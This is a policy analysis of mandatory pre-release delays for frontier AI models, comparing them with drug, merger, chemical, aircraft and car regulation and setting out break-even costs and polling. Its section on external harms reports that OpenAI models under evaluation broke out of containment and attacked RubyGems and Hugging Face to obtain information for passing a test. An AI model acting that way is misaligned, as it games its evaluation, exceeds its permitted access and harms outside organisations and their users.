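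The reliability of a flag also depends on how common dangerous models are. With the original test, about 7 percent of flagged models would be dangerous if only one release in 100 were dangerous, and 67 percent would be if 20 were. As models become more capable, more of them may be dangerous, so the same test may become a better reason for delay. It would become a worse one if models got better at recognizing tests, because more dangerous models would pass. If the test caught only 40 percent of the dangerous models, three of the original five would pass.

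At 30 percent, a single flag would not meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not, but two independent flags would. One flag might be enough for the FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard. A statute could use both standards. It could impose a brief hold after the first flag while a different team runs a different kind of test, and a longer delay only if that team also finds a danger. In the example, 13 or 14 models would wait briefly and about four would wait longer.

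### Two replies to weak tests

Opponents of a legal veto say the tests are too weak to support one. If seven flags in ten are wrong, a government that blocks every flagged model will mostly block safe ones, on evidence that a competent expert could dispute. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that a duty to monitor something nobody can define cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. Officials could also abuse a veto, since one who dislikes a company can usually find a bad test score to use against it.

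This argument assumes that release is the normal course and that the government must justify any exception. It also assumes that someone can catch a dangerous model after release by monitoring its use, banning accounts or withdrawing the product. Those assumptions are reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's servers and has a flaw like the one Amazon found. They fail for an open-weight model, and they are doubtful for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a user who has received the instructions keeps them after losing the account.

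Supporters of delay also cite the unreliability of safety tests, arguing that if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the developer should wait until somebody can. After the GPT-5.5 launch, Transformer argued that the model might be perfectly safe, but that no developer, including OpenAI, should be the one to decide.

Their argument assumes that the possible harm is far worse than losing a few weeks and that waiting is itself safe. The second assumption is doubtful for hacking tools, because defenders need them too. Waiting must also produce better information. If no one runs a new test during the delay, officials will know as little on day 90 as they did on day one, and the argument for waiting will be just as strong. Taken literally, it would justify a permanent ban on every frontier model, because nobody can prove that any of them is safe.

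Since January 2025, METR has made a different objection to relying on pre-release tests, which is that a model can be dangerous inside the company before any public launch. Better tests at release would not address this risk. The objection supports testing earlier and more often, and it weakens the case for any law that treats one examination before launch as the main protection.

The case for delay is therefore stronger when it rests on what a particular test found and what testers could learn during the delay. The pathogen result would justify a short hold if a second team could use the time to attack the finished product's filters or run a trial with novices. The time needed depends on the question. The 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would allow many attempts to break a safeguard, since the British institute took six hours to break GPT-5.5's. But 45 days would have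 been too short for METR's study at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks and still produced an estimate as wide as 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

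## What have approval and waiting rules done in other industries?

Regulators of drugs, chemicals, mergers, aircraft and cars have decades of experience with the kinds of approval and waiting rules proposed for AI. The 30-day wait before a human drug trial is the best model for a short delay, because officials can stop a trial when the company has supplied too little evidence, without having to prove a danger. Approval rules have a more mixed record. They protect the public only if the reviewers understand the product, and some studies suggest that reviewers make worse decisions just before a deadline.

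| Industry | Design | Time allowed | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drug trials | Waiting period | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Sale of new drugs | Approval rule | Target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | The drug stays off the market |
| Large mergers | Waiting period, then a court-ordered block | Usually 30 days, with one extension | The merger may go ahead |
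| New chemicals | Waiting period until 2016, approval rule since | 90 days | Production could begin until 2016; now it cannot |
| Aircraft | Approval rule, with many checks delegated to the manufacturer | No fixed limit | The aircraft cannot enter service |
| Cars | Self-certification, then recalls | None | The car goes on sale |

### The 30-day wait before a human trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless officials impose a clinical hold.

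A clinical hold is an order to delay a trial or suspend one that has started. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risk. Officials normally try to resolve the problem with the company first, but they can skip this step if patients face an immediate and serious risk. They can give the order by telephone and have up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Once the company has answered every objection, officials have another 30 days to respond. The trial cannot go ahead until they agree, so after an objection the company needs approval and can no longer proceed just by waiting.

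In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. The most common reasons for a hold concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and companies could have avoided many of the holds by following the agency's guidelines. The system can therefore sort applications quickly, but we can't tell from these numbers how many injuries it prevented, because nobody ran the trials that officials stopped.

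When the FDA wrote its procedures for putting studies on hold, some commenters wanted a hold to take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals, except where participants' safety was at stake. The agency answered that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin. There is much the same dispute over Anthropic's draft bill, which would require a court ruling before any halt.

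For AI, the most useful part of the clinical hold is the power to impose one because information is missing. An official with the FDA's power could have held GPT-5.6 Sol until someone ran a better test, because METR had no robust estimate of its time horizon. By contrast, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires officials to determine that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so a gap in the evidence would usually favor release.

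The FDA's timetable could be slow for a company that fixes its product quickly. Under that timetable, if officials held the pathogen model on the day of the finding and took the full 30 days to explain why, a developer that answered at once might still wait until day 60, 39 days after the planned launch. The House bill would give the Secretary only 14 days to respond to a developer that had fixed its model.

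A first drug trial also exposes far fewer people than a public AI launch. The participants have consented and doctors watch them closely, so wrongly allowing a trial to begin does limited harm. The nearest equivalent in AI is the first stage of a staged release, but the people a misused model could harm have not consented to the risk.

### Approval before sale

After the human trials, the company needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. A slow review harms patients the drug would have helped, and a mistaken approval harms those who take the drug.

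Congress tried to speed up reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies help pay for reviews and the FDA commits to target dates. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Economists estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

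That comparison relied on reports of side effects that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases. Medical records suggest that Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent were fatal and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, the total loss was between 627,000 and 998,000 years. Even the lower figure is twice the highest estimate of the years of life gained from faster reviews. An FDA official disputed the assumptions behind the heart attack estimate, and the agency might have approved Vioxx under the slower system too. But the case shows that one mistake about a popular product can outweigh the benefits of many good decisions.

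*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared established types of medical devices that the FDA moved to a less strict regulatory class with similar types that it did not move. The strictest class generally requires clinical evidence and costs a company about $75 million per device, compared with about $24 million for the middle class. When the FDA moved devices from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and device submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent. Serious adverse events also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

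When the FDA moved devices from the middle regulatory class to the lightest, where companies generally only register their facilities, serious adverse events fell. Rogers attributes this partly to manufacturers losing a legal defense against injury claims. The safety results are less certain than the results on innovation. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which reviewed an earlier version of Rogers's paper, called the adverse-event results for the first group "somewhat noisy", with "mixed signs".

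Rogers also finds that the effect of review depends on how mature the technology is. While companies are still learning how a type of device fails, lighter review can encourage innovation but increase risk. Once those failures are well understood, regulators can relax the review without making the device less safe. This suggests starting with strict rules and loosening them later, whereas Anthropic suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach to AI and adapt it as models advance and evaluation methods mature. Both positions have some logic, because reviewers learn most from examining a technology when it is new, but that is also when they know least about how to test it. A short hold that officials can extend to obtain specific evidence therefore suits a new technology better than either a full approval process or no power to delay a release.

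### What deadlines do to reviewers

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. They first put the rate of severe problems at 14 percent, against 3 percent for other drugs. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes the correction. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, or left the market. The rate for 226 other drugs was 5 percent.

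Those percentages amount to about 13 of the 88 drugs in the first group and 11 drugs in the second. At the lower rate, four or five of the 88 would have had problems, so the finding rests on about nine extra cases. A few disputed classifications could change it considerably.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen by a factor of twelve. Before the deadlines existed, the chance of approval did not peak in the sixth month. In a smaller sample of 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

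The explanation is that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear. The FDA also stood to lose fee income if it missed deadlines, and in 2008 fees paid for about half of its $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that reviewers cut short their final discussions about warning labels and managing risks.

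FDA economists dispute the link between approvals near a deadline and later safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) argues that the 2012 analysis contained errors and left out obvious confounding factors, and that the link disappears after correcting for them. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and also found no link with the timing of the review. But another 2017 study, of 222 drugs, did find more safety problems after approvals near a deadline, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017). The 222-drug study counted official safety communications as well as warnings and withdrawals, which may explain part of the difference.

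Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant change in the overall rate of black-box warnings after the 1992 law. This is weaker evidence against Carpenter than it may seem, because deadlines could have made last-minute decisions worse while the extra staff paid for by fees made other decisions better.

Reviewers also seem to rush without a legal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6 percent of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including deaths. The rush might cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but Cohen and colleagues could not measure how many patients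 benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so they call the overall effect on welfare unclear.

Deadlines clearly change when officials decide, and it is plausible but unproven that they also make the decisions less safe. An AI law could put more pressure on reviewers than the drug law does, because a drug stays off the market when the FDA is late, while OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release the model if the review were late. Cohen and colleagues suggest a second review for some drugs approved in busy periods, before the final go-ahead. An AI statute could instead allow one extension when a test result is unclear, so that an official would not have to choose on the last day between clearing the model and declaring it dangerous.

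### When time runs out: mergers and chemicals

US merger law lets officials extend a waiting period when they need more evidence. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. Officials can make a "second request" for evidence, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply it. After that, the government has to go to court to stop the merger. Officials make second requests for only a few percent of reported mergers, so most companies face a short and predictable wait.

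In the pathogen case, officials could use the same procedure to demand access to the finished product. If they asked on the day of the finding and the developer took five days to provide it, the wait would end on day 35, two weeks after the planned launch. Taking longer to provide access would only extend the developer's wait. But officials would need to be more willing to sue over a release of weights than over an ordinary merger, because a court can sometimes break up a merged company, but nobody can recall the weights of an open model.

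Congress has tried both allowing new chemicals to be produced if regulators don't act and prohibiting production until they do. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice and could begin production if the agency took no action. The law did not require the company to test the chemical first. When the EPA let the period expire, it might have found the chemical safe or might have had no useful data. Khan makes a similar criticism of the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint.

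In 2016 Congress changed the law so that production cannot begin until the EPA has made a decision about a new chemical's risk. If the EPA misses its 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee but still has to finish the review. Reviews often take much longer, and manufacturers complain about the backlog. The older rule exposed the public to chemicals that nobody had properly examined, while the newer one also delays harmless chemicals when the EPA is short of staff. Congress would face the same choice with an AI testing office, and a small budget would worsen the problems with either rule.

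### Aircraft and delegated checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft and its parts through type certification, and separately approves the manufacturer's production of copies. It delegates many of the checks to manufacturers, whose employees act on the agency's behalf. This gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but those engineers work for the company that wants to sell it.

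The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approval rules can fail. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that the software relied on one such sensor although the plane had two, contrary to an FAA requirement. A faulty sensor set off MCAS in two crashes less than five months apart, which killed 346 people. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that the plane "was compliant and not safe".

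*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process but that weaknesses in it led to a serious misunderstanding of the MCAS software. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Its guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in an existing aircraft model. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee found that a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency.

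Delegation has also been part of a system that made commercial flying very safe, so the MAX does not prove that companies should never check their own products. It does show that the regulator must still be able to understand and challenge safety findings itself. The FRONTIER Act addresses the failure to pass on concerns by requiring private assessors to report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. Its new office, which is unfunded, would have more trouble understanding those reports well enough to challenge them.

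The problem with modified aircraft also matters for AI, because developers often justify a new model by comparing it with an older one, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Fable 5. A regulator can accept the comparison for unchanged parts, but should test new abilities and tools separately.

A regulator that approves products before release also needs the power to suspend them afterward. The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash and grounded it only after the second, in March 2019. The plane stayed grounded until the agency cleared it 20 months later.

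### Cars and recalls

US car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official has to approve a new model before it goes on sale. If a safety defect appears, the manufacturer must recall the cars and repair them for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the company refuses. This system avoids delaying safe cars, but drivers may find the defect first, and many owners never bring their cars in for repair.

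Software updates make recalls faster. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because of weak safeguards in its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and it sent out an update to fix the problem. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. An AI developer can also repair a filter in hours, but someone still has to test the repair.

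A model on the developer's servers is easier to recall than a car, since the company can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A quick recall may protect the public well enough from many ordinary faults without delaying release, though it could come too late for the pathogen model. Self-certification also requires a standard. Car manufacturers certify against detailed federal standards, many with a specified test, while AI developers mostly write their own thresholds.

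### The objections to an FDA for AI

Supporters of approval rules often point to the FDA. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) argues that governments should seriously consider an approval regime for frontier AI, but should build the necessary foundations before applying it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that regulators could follow a model through several stages of development, as the FDA does with a drug, so that fewer new dangers are discovered after approval. It also cites nuclear power, where a company needs separate permission to build a reactor and to operate it. A similar AI law would cover training as well as release.

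Critics of comparing AI models to drugs object that the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, so a trial can measure whether its benefits to patients outweigh its harms. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and its worst effects may come from attackers trying to defeat its safeguards. An approved drug's chemical formula also stays the same, while developers regularly change their models and customers connect them to new tools.

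Critics also say approval would take too long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. A ten-month review of the first model would have ended about eight months after the second was released. Mark and Scher consider approval rules sound in principle but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too burdensome for a technology that changes this quickly.

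Another objection is that approval favors established companies. Rogers found that smaller companies with less regulatory experience increased their innovation most after the FDA relaxed its device rules. This objection matters less for a law that covers only the few companies that can spend billions on a model, but it would matter more if legislators lowered the computing threshold.

The FDA also has much more evidence than an AI regulator would. Human trials typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, and about 90 percent of the drugs that enter them are never approved. Yet in the study that Brennan describes, 32 percent of 222 approved drugs had a new safety problem after approval, although only three were withdrawn. Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee such problems from the data available before approval. An AI regulator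 with a few weeks of test results should expect to miss more, and waiting longer without gathering new data would not help.

These objections are strong against requiring approval for every new model but much weaker against a short hold after a specific bad result, because officials would not have to judge all of the model's uses.

AI regulators would also have difficulty learning from their own mistakes. Researchers could debate the effects of drug deadlines only because they could compare hundreds of approvals with years of records on side effects, and they still disagree. With about five frontier laboratories, collecting as many AI reviews could take decades. A law could at least require officials to record when each review began and ended, what the tests found, and what went wrong after release, so that researchers could later check whether the delays helped.

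## Do the benefits of a mandatory delay exceed its costs?

A mandatory delay is worth its cost when the possible harm is very large and someone uses the time to repair the model or test it properly. Under one plausible set of assumptions, delaying a large developer's release for 45 days is worthwhile only if the possible harm exceeds about $41 billion. A pandemic would easily cause that much harm, but a few minor software flaws would not.

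Supporters of a mandatory delay argue that developers do not bear all the harm their models cause, that waiting puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, that companies can drop voluntary promises, and that some harms are irreversible. Opponents answer that a delay holds back useful products, helps Chinese rivals and gives officials a power they could misuse.

### Would developers wait without a law?

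A developer collects the revenue from an early launch, but other people may suffer most of the damage if the model is dangerous. The developer's own losses are also limited, because it cannot pay out more than it owns.

Cyberattacks in 2026 show how people outside an AI company can be hurt. In May, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). A breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office.

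In July, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called the attack "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, contain it and work out whether customers' data was affected. It found unauthorized access to some internal data sets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models, according to Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*.

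These attacks are good evidence that a developer's mistakes harm other people, but weaker evidence for delaying releases. The RubyGems and Hugging Face attacks happened during testing, so an order against a launch would not have prevented them.

The competition argument for a mandatory delay is that cautious companies lose customers to less cautious ones, so each launches sooner than it would if its rivals also waited. Amodei's behavior fits this argument. He has promised to slow development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), and has asked Congress to regulate every frontier company. But a company might also ask for regulation to burden its rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

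Short waits seem tolerable, since Anthropic and OpenAI both kept competing after the holds of June and July. A wait of several months would probably create much stronger pressure to launch.

A mandatory delay also solves only part of the competition problem. If the law delays one company's model because of a bad test result, that company still loses customers to rivals whose models passed. But the company cannot choose to take the risk and release anyway, and a rival whose model had the same fault would have to delay too.

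Voluntary promises have a mixed record. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules and grades developers on their practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The index also finds that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* concludes that governance has to go beyond voluntary frameworks, with outside audits and serious penalties for companies that break the rules.

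Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without being ordered to, even though the index criticizes the company for weakening its promise to pause. Developers sometimes delay releases voluntarily, but the public cannot count on them to do so.

One argument for a mandatory delay is that a release could cause irreversible harm, while a developer who waits 45 days can still launch. This argument is strongest for open-weight models and models that could help people develop dangerous pathogens. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, so the argument depends mainly on disasters that have not happened. It would be unwise to wait for one as proof, but without past cases, estimates of the probability are largely guesswork.

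### Later benefits and weaker defenses

A delay holds back a model's useful applications as well as its dangerous ones. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* argues that laboratories learn to fix AI's known flaws by experimenting, and that ruling out deployment because of some risks is shortsighted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues for light-touch rules on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In the Washington Examiner, Londono warned that rigid rules could "smother" the technology before people fully understood its benefits.

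These objections apply less to a short hold, because the developer can keep experimenting and the public can still use older models. Users go without the new model's improvements for a few weeks.

The loss from a delay is most serious in computer security. Hugging Face said it had detected and analyzed the July intrusion "largely with AI of our own", and TechCentral.ie reports that the company used a Chinese model running on its own machines. If an attacker has a strong model and the defender has to wait for one, a delay can increase the harm it is meant to prevent.

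A staged release addresses part of this objection by giving selected defenders early access. Hugging Face also coped without an exclusive new American model, which suggests that defenders do not always need the latest release.

### Competition with China

RANE warned in June that the government's limits on frontier models could both slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. CAISI estimated in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. A 45-day hold is less than a fifth of that lead, and a developer may still train its next model during the hold, so the technical lead might hardly shrink.

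The danger to foreign sales is more immediate, because a customer who switches to a Chinese model during the delay may not come back. Longer orders would also change the comparison, since three full renewals under the FRONTIER Act could stop a release for 405 days, longer than the estimated lead.

Chinese progress also limits what an American delay can achieve. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model eight months later, the American order gives the world at most eight months to prepare. That time is valuable if software companies repair their systems or laboratories tighten controls on dangerous materials, but if nobody prepares, the delay only postpones the danger.

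Some national security experts think the AI race is too risky. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of survey respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, but there were only 111 of them, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey. It opened on April 30, soon after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The finding undermines the claim that all security experts want to go faster, but it doesn't show that they would support a particular delay.

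### Entrenching the largest developers

Opponents of licensing have long suspected that big AI companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. When Altman discussed licensing with a Senate committee in 2023, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity called licensing a "regulatory moat". The group's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* predicted that compliance costs would hinder competition and let China narrow the gap. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2025) argues that mandatory approval disproportionately burdens start-ups, smaller companies and open-source developers.

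A delay that applies only after a bad test result avoids most of these costs, because a company whose model passes doesn't have to apply for approval or wait. A law can also exempt small developers. But a company with one product is still more vulnerable to a delay. If officials hold its model for 45 days, it may have nothing to sell, while a large developer can keep selling an earlier version.

A related danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Large companies have the staff to help write technical standards and the money to hire the people who enforce them. However, rejecting a mandatory rule does not prevent capture. Officials showed the voluntary federal framework of August 2026 to the participating companies and kept it from everyone else. A published statute with public decisions would at least let smaller competitors see how the government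 treated their rivals.

### Favors and political demands

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that officials who can delay a launch, and with it a company's revenue, can demand concessions. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, was opposing a reported White House plan in May to review AI models before release. The demands might begin with safeguards against hacking and later become "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Loesel points to China, where a light registration requirement grew into the present approval system.

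The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with free-market groups about regulation, has a similar fear. It argues that under the secret framework, officials could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration's separate fight with Anthropic over defense contracts gives the worry some basis.

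Loesel and the Center for American Progress disagree about the remedy. Loesel would keep CAISI's tests voluntary, with companies sharing especially capable models a few weeks before release. The Center proposes a statute that would let the government temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

In June, officials forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models without a dedicated statute, and they could try to do so again, which favors the second approach. China's example is weaker evidence because American companies can go to independent courts. Loesel's point about leverage still applies to any delay that depends on a vague standard, because a company facing a big launch may give in rather than sue.

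### Would companies test less?

If a bad result can stop a launch, a company has a reason to avoid tests it might fail. Suppose five planned models are dangerous, voluntary testing finds four of them, and developers delay two of the four. If a mandatory delay discouraged testing so much that companies found only two, the law would delay two models, the same number as without it.

The usual answer is to require certain tests and have outsiders run them. This works for known dangers with established tests, but less well for exploratory research, in which a company's own staff look for problems that no regulator has thought of. A law could protect that research by treating prompt reports favorably and punishing concealment much more heavily than a bad test result.

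The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about what the European law covers may partly explain OpenAI's silence about RubyGems. It recommends reading the law's reporting duty more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. A delay rule would need both even more, because companies would have more to lose by reporting a danger.

### The break-even calculation

A delay pays when

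*p × h × a × L > C*

Here *p* is the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, *h* is the chance that a dangerous model released on schedule would cause serious harm, *a* is the share of that harm the delay averts, *L* is the size of the loss, and *C* is the cost of waiting.

In the earlier example of 100 releases, a single flag had a 30 percent chance of being right. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing the harm, and a delay averts half of that harm, then delaying a flagged release averts 1.5 percent of the possible loss on average (0.30 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.015).

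A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would normally take in about $6.16 billion in 45 days. If it lost a tenth of those sales during a 45-day delay, it would lose about $616 million. Dividing that by 0.015 gives a break-even loss of about $41 billion. At $13 million per life, close to the value the US Transportation Department uses, that is equivalent to around 3,200 deaths.

The 30 percent figure comes from a hypothetical worked example. The other inputs are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

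| Change to the assumptions | Cost of waiting | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $616 million | $41 billion |
| Two independent tests flag the model, so the flag is right 77% of the time | $616 million | $16 billion |
| The delay lasts 20 days and averts the same share of harm | $274 million | $18 billion |
| A dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing the harm | $616 million | $411 billion |
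| Nobody retests or repairs the model, so the delay averts only 5% of the harm | $616 million | $411 billion |
| Users and defenders lose another $2 billion | $2.6 billion | $174 billion |

A delay is much easier to justify if it is shorter or if there is a second test, and ten times harder to justify if nothing is done during it. If all three probabilities were half as large as assumed, the break-even loss would rise eightfold, to about $329 billion.

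The size of the possible disaster matters even more. Suppose the pathogen model from the earlier example could contribute to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion. With the other assumptions unchanged, the delay's benefits would exceed its costs if a dangerous model had more than a 0.4 percent chance of causing the pandemic. If the worst plausible result were instead $2 billion in damage from cyberattacks, the expected saving would be $600 million, slightly less than the lost sales, even if a dangerous model were certain to cause the damage and the delay averted all of it.

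That example also shows that the statute's threshold for catastrophic risk, $1 billion in damage, is too low by itself to justify a 45-day halt at a very large company. It may still be a sensible threshold for requiring tests and reports, which cost much less.

### Why lost sales are a poor measure

A delay can cost society less than the developer loses in sales. Some customers will buy the same product 45 days later. Others will buy from a competitor, which moves revenue from the developer to another company. The developer also saves some of the cost of running the model.

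The developer's financial losses can also understate the cost of a delay, because users often value a product at more than its price and other people may benefit without paying. If a model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year, and the delay pushed all of those benefits back by 45 days, about 1,200 more people would die, and the developer's accounts would not include that loss. This assumption is extreme, since researchers would still have older models.

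Measuring the cost of a delay by lost revenue also makes the break-even loss depend on the developer's size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the same calculation gives a break-even loss of only $411 million. A regulator that relied on lost sales would stop small companies far more readily than large ones, even though a model is no less dangerous when a bigger company makes it. Opponents of licensing fear this outcome.

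A better estimate would include the benefits users lose, the attacks defenders fail to stop without the model, and any lasting loss of business to foreign developers, but exclude sales that are only postponed or go to a domestic competitor. In cybersecurity, the attacks a delay allows could do more harm than the attacks it prevents. If so, withholding the model from defenders would not be justified, however large the possible loss. For pathogens, immediate public access has a smaller defensive benefit and the possible loss is larger, so the case for waiting is much stronger.

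### What the public wants

Most Americans support mandatory testing, at least when a pollster describes it briefly. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June survey of likely voters. In one question, respondents chose between voluntary review and a rule that companies be "required to submit" their most advanced models "for government safety review" before release. Another question described a bill requiring safety tests before release and included the objection that the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

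A week later, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked whether people supported letting the federal government stop the launch of any AI system "found to pose a risk". Verasight reported separately that 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans supported it.

The questions in three other polls were more general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers views of the government's record. Claims Journal reports a Quinnipiac University poll on safety and innovation, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC.

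| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11; ±4.2 points | Should government review before release be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | Support a bill requiring safety tests before release? | 71% support, 13% oppose |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 18–19; ±2.8 points | Let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk? | 81% support, 19% oppose |
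| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June 16–July 19; ±3.5 points | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% about right |
| Quinnipiac, in Claims Journal | 1,202 adults, September 24–27; ±3.5 points | Should safety come before innovation? | 81% yes |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | US adults; published October 8 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

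AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight ways of asking about federal oversight and finds majority support with each, ranging from 59 to 78 percent. The institute surveyed volunteers from online panels, who may not represent all voters. Annenberg, which selects its panel randomly, also found that few people think the government has regulated too much. Young voters are less sure about mandatory review, which 50 percent of those aged 18 to 34 preferred in the institute's survey.

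Support also falls when people can say they are unsure. Verasight's results on blocking a release include no undecided answers. When it asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, 49 percent chose the government, 15 percent chose the companies and 35 percent were not sure. The survey took place while Anthropic's models were under export controls, but 56 percent said they didn't know enough about that case to say whom they trusted. Forty-three percent thought the industry's proposals for regulation were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were meant mainly to protect the public.

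Poll results on China depend on the question. Claims Journal reports that 69 percent agreed it was important to stay ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as extremely or very important, while about eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control.

People who support blocking a model "found" to pose a risk are assuming that the finding is correct. No one answering these questions was told that most of the models a test flags might be safe, or asked how long they would be willing to wait to find out.

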